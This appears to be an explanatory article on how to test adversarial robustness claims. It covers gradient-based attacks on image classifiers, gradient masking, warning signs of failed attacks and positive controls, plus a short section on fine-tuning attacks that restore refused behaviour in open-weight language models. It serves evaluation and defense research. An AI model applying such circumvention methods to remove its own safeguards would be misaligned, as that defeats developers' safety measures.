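# Testing robustness claims: adaptive attacks, sanity checks, and their use on fine-tuning resistance

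## Robustness claims and the gradient-masking failures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs while someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model themselves and counting how often they succeed. But an attack can fail either because the model has no weakness to exploit or because the attack searched badly, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. In the years up to 2018, researchers working on image classifiers published many defenses that scored well because the attacks used to test them searched badly. Most current methods for testing robustness claims grew out of the discovery of this problem.

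### The parts of a claim

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images with a change too small for a person to see that still alters how a neural network labels them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the phenomenon, which is still under study, with a network that labels one photograph "panda" and mislabels a second that looks identical. The 2013 paper also found that such images often fool other networks, including ones trained on different data, so an attacker can build an image on one model and use it against another. Usage of the term has since changed. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined it, noted that the field has no standard definition, and he prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause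 a mistake.

An attacker who can change an image without limit always wins, for example by replacing the whole picture. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The threat model usually also sets an attack budget, written ε, which caps the distance between the original image and the altered one. Under the ℓ∞ distance, no single pixel value may change by more than ε, while the ℓ2 distance limits the overall size of the change. A common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

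A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defense, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that black-box attacks are weaker but more realistic, since companies that sell access to a model rarely let customers look inside. Evaluators still mostly use white-box attacks, because a model that withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one with less, and the reverse does not hold. Security researchers also follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a defender should assume the workings of the defense will leak and rely only on small secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

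Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give a model of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. The quantity behind such a claim is the worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its true label, f the classifier, D the distance, and L the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula takes the worst version x′ of each image that the budget allows, then averages the loss over images. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of images an attacker can cause the model to misclassify. One minus this share is robust accuracy, the share the model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget.

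The maximum inside the brackets is the hard part. A small color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8 brightness levels leaves up to 17 values for each, so the candidates run to roughly 10 to the power 3,780. Attackers use the gradient instead, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel so that the loss rises fastest. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step of full size in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

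$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),\,y))\big)$$

At each step the attack computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel up or down by α according to the gradient's sign, and then applies Π, which moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. In one of the paper's settings α is 2 and the budget is 8, so four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the range, and the remaining steps let the attack adjust its direction.

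### What a failed attack proves

The same work shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and attacked it in several ways with the budget fixed at 8. The classifier got 87.3% of the images right without any attack, 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. They also attacked it with adversarial images built on other networks. Accuracy was 64.2% on images from a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% on images from a copy trained only on ordinary photographs, so an evaluator who tried only that last attack could have reported that the model was nearly invulnerable.

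The true robust accuracy of that classifier is at most 45.8%. An image that one attack has broken stays broken, whatever other attacks do with it, whereas an image that has survived every attack so far may fall to the next one. So each attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and further attacks can only lower it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write the point as a subtraction. Call the worst-case loss of a model L(θ), and the loss that a particular attack a manages to cause L̂(θ, a). The difference,

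$$\mathrm{obscurity}(\theta, a) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, a)$$

is never negative. It measures how many adversarial examples exist that the attack does not find. Ordinary test accuracy has no such bias, because its sampling error falls on either side of the truth and shrinks as the test set grows. Obscurity does not shrink with more images. Only a better attack reduces it.

Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Random testing does not help the defender much. If a system fails once in a billion tries, an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. For some models, researchers can prove a lower bound on robustness, which is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. In 2019, though, the provable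 levels were often orders of magnitude below what the best unproven defenses appeared to reach, and the proofs generally covered only the particular images that someone had checked. Most defenses have only an upper bound, and how informative it is depends on how hard people have tried to lower it.

### Combining attacks image by image

An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. Reporting the accuracy under the strongest single attack can overstate robustness. Suppose a classifier gets ten images right when they are left alone. One attack breaks only images 1 to 5, and another breaks only images 6 to 10. Each attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but a real attacker can run both on every image and keep whichever result works, so the robust accuracy is 0%.

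Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the per-example figure. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the classifier is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. The figure to report is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\; f(a(x))$$

For image 3, the first attack scores 0 and the second scores 1, so the minimum is 0. The minimum is also 0 for each of the other nine images. The faulty calculation first averages each attack's scores over the images, then takes the minimum of those averages. Its result is never lower than the per-example figure, and it is higher whenever no single attack breaks every image that at least one attack breaks.

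The ten-image case is extreme. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. But *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that different attacks can reach similar robust accuracy on one model while succeeding on different images, and that for some classifiers one attack fails dramatically where another works well. An evaluator cannot know beforehand which situation applies, and once the attacks have run, calculating the correct combined result takes no extra work. It also gives each defense a single number under a shared threat model, so defenses can be compared even when A looks better against one attack and B against another.

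### Gradient masking

PGD uses the gradient to decide how to change an image. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of a few coarse levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the classifier's input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting image. The classifier labels that image correctly, and the evaluator counts this as a success for the defense. But a change large enough to push some pixels across a rounding threshold may fool the classifier as easily as before.

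*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this category of defense gradient masking: the model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples, though the examples still exist. The paper demonstrated this by training a substitute model on the target's outputs, using the substitute's gradients to make adversarial images, and giving those images to the target. One target, defended against changes of 0.15, misclassified up to 71.25% of them. The same attack failed when the defense covered changes of 0.3, which suggested that robustness to large changes differs in kind from robustness to tiny ones. Masking is very easy to produce: citing Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), Uesato and colleagues note that a model that outputs only a label instead of probabilities loses its useful gradients but keeps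 all its adversarial examples.

Training can also cause gradient masking unintentionally. Adversarial training generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that when the one-step attack generates these images, training can succeed either by making the model robust or by distorting its gradients so that the attack produces harmless images. The paper's experiments found the second outcome. Attacks on the trained models produced images so easy that even undefended models classified them correctly.

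Athalye and colleagues distinguish such learned masking from obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defense itself guarantees that gradients will fail. They classify obfuscated gradients by cause.

Shattered gradients are missing or point the wrong way because the defense contains an operation that is numerically unstable or has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), which changes in jumps as the pixel value changes.

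Stochastic gradients come from randomness at inference time. One defense enlarges each image by a small random amount and pads it randomly before classifying it. The next run will resize and pad the image differently, so the gradient from one run does not match the classifier used in the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a network in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. A gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors, so it either shrinks toward zero or grows extremely large. PixelDefend works roughly this way. It "purifies" an image pixel by pixel, moving it toward images that are likely under a model of natural images, and passes only the purified version to the classifier.

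### Nine defenses from one conference

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed how common the problem was. They started with the defenses accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and selected those that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Nine remained, including a method for detecting adversarial images that its designers had not proposed as a defense.

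The three researchers attacked each defense under the threat model in its own paper, so that a success would refute the paper's actual claim rather than a stronger one. They ran each attack until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They used the whole test set for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into a thousand categories, they used 1,000 random images and tried to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Carlini and colleagues later reported that reimplementing the defenses took five times as long as evaluating them.

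| Defense | Cause of gradient failure | Dataset and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG compression, patch replacement and others) | shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
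| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as fully broken and one, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. Mucsányi and colleagues say that seven of the nine "do not work", which is a little too strong for Defense-GAN. That defense replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Some of the images the network can produce are adversarial, and a perfect version of the defense would have let all of those through unchanged. The actual version searches imperfectly and often returns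 a different image, and this imprecision held the attack to a 45% success rate.

Attacks by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy far below what the original evaluations had reported. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend and from 32.8% to 0 for random resizing. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. In several cases the designers had considered the stronger attack and dismissed it. For random resizing, they called an attack over more of the random choices computationally impossible, and for PixelDefend, they judged that gradients through the whole purification procedure would vanish. These were reasons the attack would be hard to carry out, but the papers treated them as evidence that the model was safe. The original test of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the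 network, used only one gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues overcame each obstacle by substituting an approximate gradient for the broken one, averaging over the randomness, or rewriting the problem to remove the defense's computational loop.

Uesato and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion using an attack that needs no gradients because it estimates the slope from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed images. The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10%, compared with 75% under a weaker attack than the one above. They also examined the winner of a 2017 defense competition, a network that cleans images before classification. It had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial images built on the undefended classifier. The defense's gradients were usable, but the earlier evaluation had never computed them through the cleaning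 network. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the whole system, accuracy fell to 0%. An evaluation can therefore go wrong even without masked gradients if its attack targets the wrong model, and this failure is just as easy to miss.

Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured. Part of the reason is that the method adds no rounding, randomness or loop to the classifier. It also needs working gradients, because it runs PGD on each training image and lowers the loss at whatever PGD finds. If the gradients were badly masked, the model would have nothing to learn from. This is no guarantee, since in the one-step case training produced a model whose gradients misled the attack. Mądry and colleagues had checked for a similar problem with PGD by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The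 runs ended at nearly the same loss, with no outliers to suggest that PGD was missing an image with much higher loss. Their evaluation had also covered every symptom of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues later listed.

The gradient-free attack provides a separate check on adversarial training. It left an adversarially trained network with 51% accuracy, compared with 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of images resisted PGD but not the gradient-free attack. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", which is fair because both attacks might miss the same examples. The claim that held up is also modest. The model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images, and training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. The claim for cascade adversarial training held up because its developers had run a strong attack themselves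 and claimed only 16% accuracy, at a perturbation budget where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

The guidelines for testing defenses came directly out of this episode. Athalye and colleagues ended their study with advice, above all that every evaluation should include an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is finished, with full knowledge of it and no restriction except the threat model. A year later, two of the three joined Mądry, Goodfellow and others to write the much longer guide by Carlini and colleagues. The group included each item on the guide's checklist because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed.

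### Robustness to further training

In all of these cases, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model alone. Developers of language models also make claims about attackers who change the model. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop explaining a dangerous procedure, or tries to train the knowledge out of it, and then publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further (fine-tuning), perhaps on a few examples of the missing material, and may restore the old behavior. Fine-tuning resistance is the claim that this will not happen within a stated budget. This budget limits training steps, data and compute, whereas the image budget limited distance. Carlini and colleagues excluded tampering with a network's weights from their guide, so they did not design its checks for this attacker. The upper-bound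 logic still applies, because if one fine-tuning run fails to restore the behavior, another with different data or a different learning rate may succeed.

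## Warning signs that an attack has failed

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and nobody knows which attack would give the true figure. But some results cannot occur when an attack is working well, and an evaluator can check for them without having a better attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five of these warning signs in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist a year later. Most of the checks compare success rates whose correct order is known in advance.

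### What a wrong order proves

Let S(a, ε) be the share of images that attack a breaks within budget ε, and let S*(ε) be the share that some attack could break. Suppose attack a has more information than attack b, or more steps, and still breaks fewer images:

$$S(a,\varepsilon) < S(b,\varepsilon) \le S^*(\varepsilon)$$

If attack b succeeds on more images than attack a, which should be the stronger attack, then a is missing at least S(b, ε) − S(a, ε) of the images, where S is an attack's success rate at perturbation size ε. The true shortfall can be much larger. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reports 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images built against an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The white-box attack therefore missed at least 13% of the images. Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to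 30%, which showed that the original attack had missed at least 50%.

The evaluator still has to find the cause, because the same wrong order can come from a rounding step inside the defense, a badly chosen step size, a flat loss function, or a programming mistake.

A defense can be robust even when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* includes a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. A strong white-box attack that uses gradients reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, while a black-box attack that searches at random reduced it to 93.97%. The white-box attack should have done at least as well as the black-box one, so it was falling short. But the proof shows that it overestimated the classifier's robust accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

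### Comparing attacks at the same budget

**One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones.** PGD, an iterative attack, recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it should break at least as many images as a single full-size step. It did on the classifier of Mądry and colleagues. If the single step breaks more, PGD has probably got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss but a larger one would.

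Carlini and colleagues suggest two plots for diagnosing a failing attack. One shows the success rate against the number of iterations, averaged over many attempts. The other shows the loss on a single image, which should improve for the attacker at nearly every step. If the loss fluctuates, a smaller step size may help. They also recommend starting the search from at least ten random points near the original image, in case the image itself is a bad starting point.

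**Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones.** An attacker with full access can always run the black-box attack too, so extra access cannot make the attacker weaker. Gradient-free attacks and transfer attacks are useful for this check because neither follows the defended model's gradients. Transfer attacks take adversarial images made for a substitute model and try them on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without the defense, and keeping the images that it misclassifies with high confidence. Images that several substitutes misclassify transfer better still.

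The evaluator should compare gradient-free and gradient-based attacks on each image as well as on average. The gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where the gradient-based attack fails. If there are more, the evaluator can look for what those images have in common and work out why the gradient-based attack failed on them.

Some defenders have reported this sign in their own results. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) trained networks with random weights so that the output would depend evenly on all the pixels. On MNIST, one version kept 95.8% accuracy under PGD but only 59.8% on black-box images from a public collection. They accepted that this might indicate obfuscated gradients, but suggested that the black-box accuracy was high enough for the method to have added some real robustness too. However, an undefended network kept 57.8%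 on the same images, so the defense improved black-box accuracy by only two percentage points.

**Random sampling finds adversarial images that a gradient attack misses.** Random sampling doesn't use the gradient, so if it succeeds on an image where PGD failed, PGD can be improved. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each, starting far from the original image and, after each success, sampling only at smaller distances.

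This check takes little compute, but finding no adversarial images is only weak evidence that the attack worked. If adversarial images filled just 3 parts in 100,000 of the allowed range, 100,000 random samples would include at least one about 95% of the time. But in a space of 3,072 dimensions, they can easily fill a far smaller fraction and still be easy for a working gradient attack to find.

### Raising the budget

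A larger perturbation budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the success rate of a good attack never falls as the budget grows. If it does fall, the attack is failing at the larger budget on some images that it broke at the smaller one, even though the attacker could reuse the altered versions that worked before.

A flat stretch is a less clear-cut sign, because an attack's success rate can logically stay the same as its budget grows. Still, Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger budget to bring a much higher success rate, and treat its absence as a warning sign. On CIFAR-10, Bender and colleagues reported that their best network had 73.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 73.0% at 0.07, a budget nearly five times as large. Over the same range, the accuracy of two adversarially trained networks in their comparison fell from 58.3% to 10.3% and from 68.7% to 18.6%.

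An evaluator who sees such a curve should first check that the attack can reach the edge of the larger range. Forty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.04, even if the budget allows more. That cannot explain the curve here, because the accuracy of another network that Bender and colleagues trained still fell from 39.8% to 34.3% when the budget last increased, from 0.055 to 0.07.

They concluded that the CIFAR-10 models did not suffer from obfuscated gradients, since black-box attacks consistently did worse than white-box ones. That argument is weak for the network with the flat curve. They had trained it on adversarial images from an ordinary network with the same architecture, and the black-box test images also came from another network. The same kind of training had raised a plain random-weight network's accuracy on those black-box images from 24.5% to 84.3%. So the black-box attack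 may have done badly because the network had been trained on similar images, in which case the result is not evidence that its gradients were free of obfuscation.

**An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed.** Accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing well before the attacker can replace the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image solid gray. A deterministic classifier then gives them all the same label, which is right 10% of the time if there are ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy at that budget is higher, the attack has failed.

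Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against budget and extending the curve until it reaches 100%. For an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, the evaluator can run the attack once and sort the images by the size of the change each one needed. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, a binary search on each image finds the smallest budget that works. For an unlimited attack, they recommend reporting the typical size of the change, such as the median, instead of the success rate, which should always be 100%.

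*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) applies this check to a defense that trains a network to keep its logits small. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. On the scale of 256 brightness levels, PGD reduced accuracy to 14.48% at a budget of 50, 2.07% at 100 and 0.00% at 255. These results support the paper's conclusion that the defense does not completely break PGD, but not its further conclusion that the defense does not obfuscate gradients. At a budget of 50, most CIFAR-10 images are close to unrecognizable, and an attack can cause mistakes even with poor gradients. Success at that budget does not show how many images PGD misses at the usual budget of 8.

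### Doubling the iterations

Stopping an attack too early overstates robustness if more iterations would have broken more images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to double the number of iterations and confirm that the success rate stays the same. They found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a budget of 8 generally settle within 100 to 1,000 iterations when the step size is 1. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and one defense they cite took a million iterations of white-box gradient descent. An attacker's limited resources don't justify a short run, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

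An attack's success rate may stop rising and still be lower than a better attack would achieve. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* describes running PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven different step sizes on several robust models. The runs tended to level off, but an attack that adjusts its own step size reached a higher loss in every case. Doubling the iterations would not have exposed the problem with the original runs, because that check only detects attacks that need more iterations.

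### A worked example: multiplying the logits

A small change to a classifier can set off some of these signs and leave others silent. Take a classifier with two classes. For some image, the correct class has logit z_y and the other class has logit z_o, and the gap between them, z_y − z_o, is 12. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, its gradient is

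$$\nabla_x L = (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x(z_o - z_y), \qquad 1-p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_y-z_o}}$$

The first factor is a positive number that affects only the gradient's length, and the second is the direction that closes the gap. At a gap of 12, the first factor is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves each pixel by the same amount as it would if the factor were large.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change the classifier's decisions or its adversarial examples, because the larger logit is still larger for every possible image. But the gap is now 120, so the first factor is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store (about 10⁻⁴⁵). The computer rounds the whole gradient to zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, PGD stays where it is. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*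 (2019) describes the general case, in which a large enough multiplier makes the computed gradient exactly zero for any correctly classified image.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies ordinary rounding as a source of error, in addition to numbers too small to store. Rounding causes trouble at a much smaller logit gap. Once the gap passes about 17, p_y is so close to 1 that a 32-bit number stores it as exactly 1. A program that subtracts p_y from 1 then gets zero and loses the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit. The part that raises the other logit can remain nonzero at larger gaps, so the attack keeps moving, but in a distorted direction.

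Suppose that every test image has a gap of about 12 before the multiplication, that PGD used to break many of them, and that it starts each time from the original image. The checks then give these results on the multiplied model:

| Check | Result | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| One step against PGD | Neither attack moves, so they tie | No |
| Transfer from the original model against PGD | Transfer breaks all the images that PGD used to break; PGD breaks none | Yes |
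| Random sampling | Finds an adversarial image only if they fill enough of the allowed range | Perhaps |
| Larger budget | Success stays at zero | Yes |
| Unlimited budget | PGD still does not move | Yes |
| Twice the iterations | Success stays at zero, as it should for an attack that has settled | No |

An attack that does nothing gets the best possible result on the convergence check. A gradient-free black-box attack that uses the model's probabilities may also get stuck, because it may get a probability of 1 for every input it tries. An attack that uses only the final label is unaffected, because the labels have not changed. Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one label-only attack.

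To repair PGD, the evaluator can replace the loss with the difference between the logits:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

Here it equals z_o − z_y, or −120. The formula contains no exponential, so no intermediate value shrinks to 10⁻⁵³. Its gradient is ten times the gradient of the original logit difference, so it has the same sign at every pixel. PGD now takes the same steps it would have taken on the original model in perfect arithmetic, and finds the same adversarial examples.

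Yu and colleagues point out that, with more than two classes, this repair discards most of the logits, which may weaken the attack. An extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask this loss too, so the AutoAttack suite uses a loss that does not depend on scale. Another option is to keep the cross-entropy loss but shrink the logits before calculating it. An earlier method that Yu and colleagues build on divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, so that the gap is always 1. In the two-class example, this raises the factor from 10⁻⁵³ to 0.27.

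This problem has also occurred in real defenses, without anyone multiplying the logits on purpose. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* includes a CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel. The model had 81.30% accuracy without an attack and 79.67% under a standard attack on the cross-entropy loss. A random-search black-box attack reduced accuracy to 47.99%, and a white-box attack with a loss built from logit differences reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective. The model's developers were not misled, and had themselves reported 43.17%, but an evaluator who ran only the standard attack would have been.

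*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found a related problem in a defense that weights training images by how close they lie to the boundary between classes. Although the defense does not change the logits directly, rescaling them inside PGD strengthened the gradient and noticeably lowered the measured robust accuracy. The attacker rescales the logits only while building the adversarial images, so the model under test stays the same.

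### A defense that showed none of the five signs

Many researchers have treated the absence of these five signs as evidence that a defense does not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and uses one of them as a counterexample.

That paper, *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018), proposed adding random noise inside a network during both training and use. The network learns how much noise to add at each layer, and adversarial training keeps these noise levels from shrinking to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack from 39.14% with adversarial training alone to 45.94%.

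Rakin and colleagues then went through the five signs and reported that none appeared. One-step attacks did worse than PGD, and black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones. Accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. They did not run the random-sampling check, arguing that it applies only if gradient-based attacks find no adversarial examples, and theirs found some once the budget was large enough. This misreads the check, which concerns the images that PGD fails to break at the budget for which robustness is claimed.

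They also tested convergence. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed level up to 100. They reasoned that if the noise were pushing the attack in wrong directions, extra steps should eventually have broken the defense. But each step follows a gradient from a single draw of the noise, so the hundredth gradient is as noisy as the first. With a fixed step size, the image can keep moving around a mediocre solution for as long as the attack runs.

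Popovic and colleagues attacked the noise directly. They trained two networks on ImageNet photographs, with and without the noise: a ResNet-50 on 100 of the classes and a transformer called DeiT-S on all 1,000. All the networks had adversarial training, at a budget of either 2 or 4 brightness levels, and the attack used the same budget. The researchers ran ten steps of PGD with five restarts, and then repeated the attack with one change. Before each step, they averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise (25 for the ResNet and 5 for the transformer), a technique called expectation over transformation. These are the accuracies for the version that adds noise to the weights with one learned noise level per layer:

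| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2 levels | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4 levels | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2 levels | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4 levels | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, varying where the noise went and how many separate noise levels the network could learn. Each was more robust than its noise-free counterpart under ordinary PGD, but less robust once the attack averaged its gradients. For the ResNet with 4 levels, the noise appeared to add almost 10 points of robustness but actually removed more than 6. Adversarial training still protected the networks, but the improvement credited to the noise was false.

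The warning signs did not appear because noise slows an attack without stopping it. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so more steps or a larger budget help, and an unlimited attack succeeds. Gradient-free attacks do no better than gradient-based ones, because the noise disturbs the outputs they rely on. Carlini and colleagues had already observed that randomized models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks. All the success rates are too low, but they remain in the right order. The signs were clear in the logit example because PGD did not move at all.

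The counterexample covers only one defense, and Popovic and colleagues took the results of the five checks from the original paper instead of rerunning them. The evidence that the signs are absent therefore comes mostly from small networks on CIFAR-10, while the evidence of obfuscation comes from larger networks on ImageNet. Their own results do confirm one of the checks on the ImageNet networks, since PGD beat the one-step attack every time. The averaged attack also computed up to 25 times as many gradients as the ordinary one, so part of its advantage could come from extra computation. This is less likely because Rakin and colleagues found that extra steps had stopped helping.

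The five signs still can't serve as a test that a defense passes by showing none of them. Athalye and colleagues never offered them as one, and warned when they published the list that it might not cover every case of masked gradients. In the same paper, they also used the averaging technique, which dates from 2017, to break other randomized defenses.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item. They also report that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses then known, did not. They tell readers not to follow the list mechanically when carrying out or judging an evaluation.

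But it goes well beyond the five signs. One item for randomized defenses is to average over the randomness when building adversarial examples, the step that exposed noise injection three years later. The same item includes fixing the randomness at a single value and confirming that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, something other than the noise is stopping it. Another item is to attack similar models without the defense, a form of positive control that tests the attack on a case known to be vulnerable. The fixed-randomness test and the positive control can both reveal a weak attack even when its success rates all come out in the right order.

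*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* reports that papers which tried to follow the longer list sometimes overestimated robustness anyway. It attributes this to the lack of a procedure that worked reliably without someone adjusting the attack's settings for each new defense. The list can prompt an evaluator to make those adjustments, but finding settings that work depends on the evaluator's skill and persistence.

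## Testing the attack on cases with a known answer

An evaluator can check an attack by running it on a model that is known to have adversarial examples. If the attack fails there, its failure on a defended model is no evidence that the defense works. Scientists call such a case a positive control. Medical laboratories use one when they run a blood test on a sample known to contain the substance, to check that the test can detect it before they trust a negative result from a patient.

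A positive control compares an attack's results with a known answer, whereas the warning signs compare the results with each other. The control is most informative when it closely resembles the defense under test, because an attack can work well on one model and fail on another.

### The model without its defense

The easiest control is the same model without the defense. Carlini and colleagues point out that designers often add protective parts to a base model, then make further changes to offset the side effects of those parts. They advise removing the protective parts and keeping the rest. If the attack still fails, one of the remaining changes is probably blocking it, even though that change wasn't meant to provide security. If a defense has a setting meant to make attacks harder, the attack should succeed once the evaluator turns that setting down.

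This control catches programming mistakes and badly chosen settings, but little else. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran 100 steps of PGD on an ordinary network, and its accuracy fell to 0%. PGD would do about as well on the model that rounds its pixels if the evaluator removed the rounding. The evaluator would learn that the code works, but not whether the attack works with the rounding in place.

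### Removing one component at a time

When a defense has several parts that can each block an attack, removing them one at a time (an ablation study) helps to show which ones do. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did this for a defense that copies each image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The combining step, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest remaining score, and outputs the third-highest result for each class.

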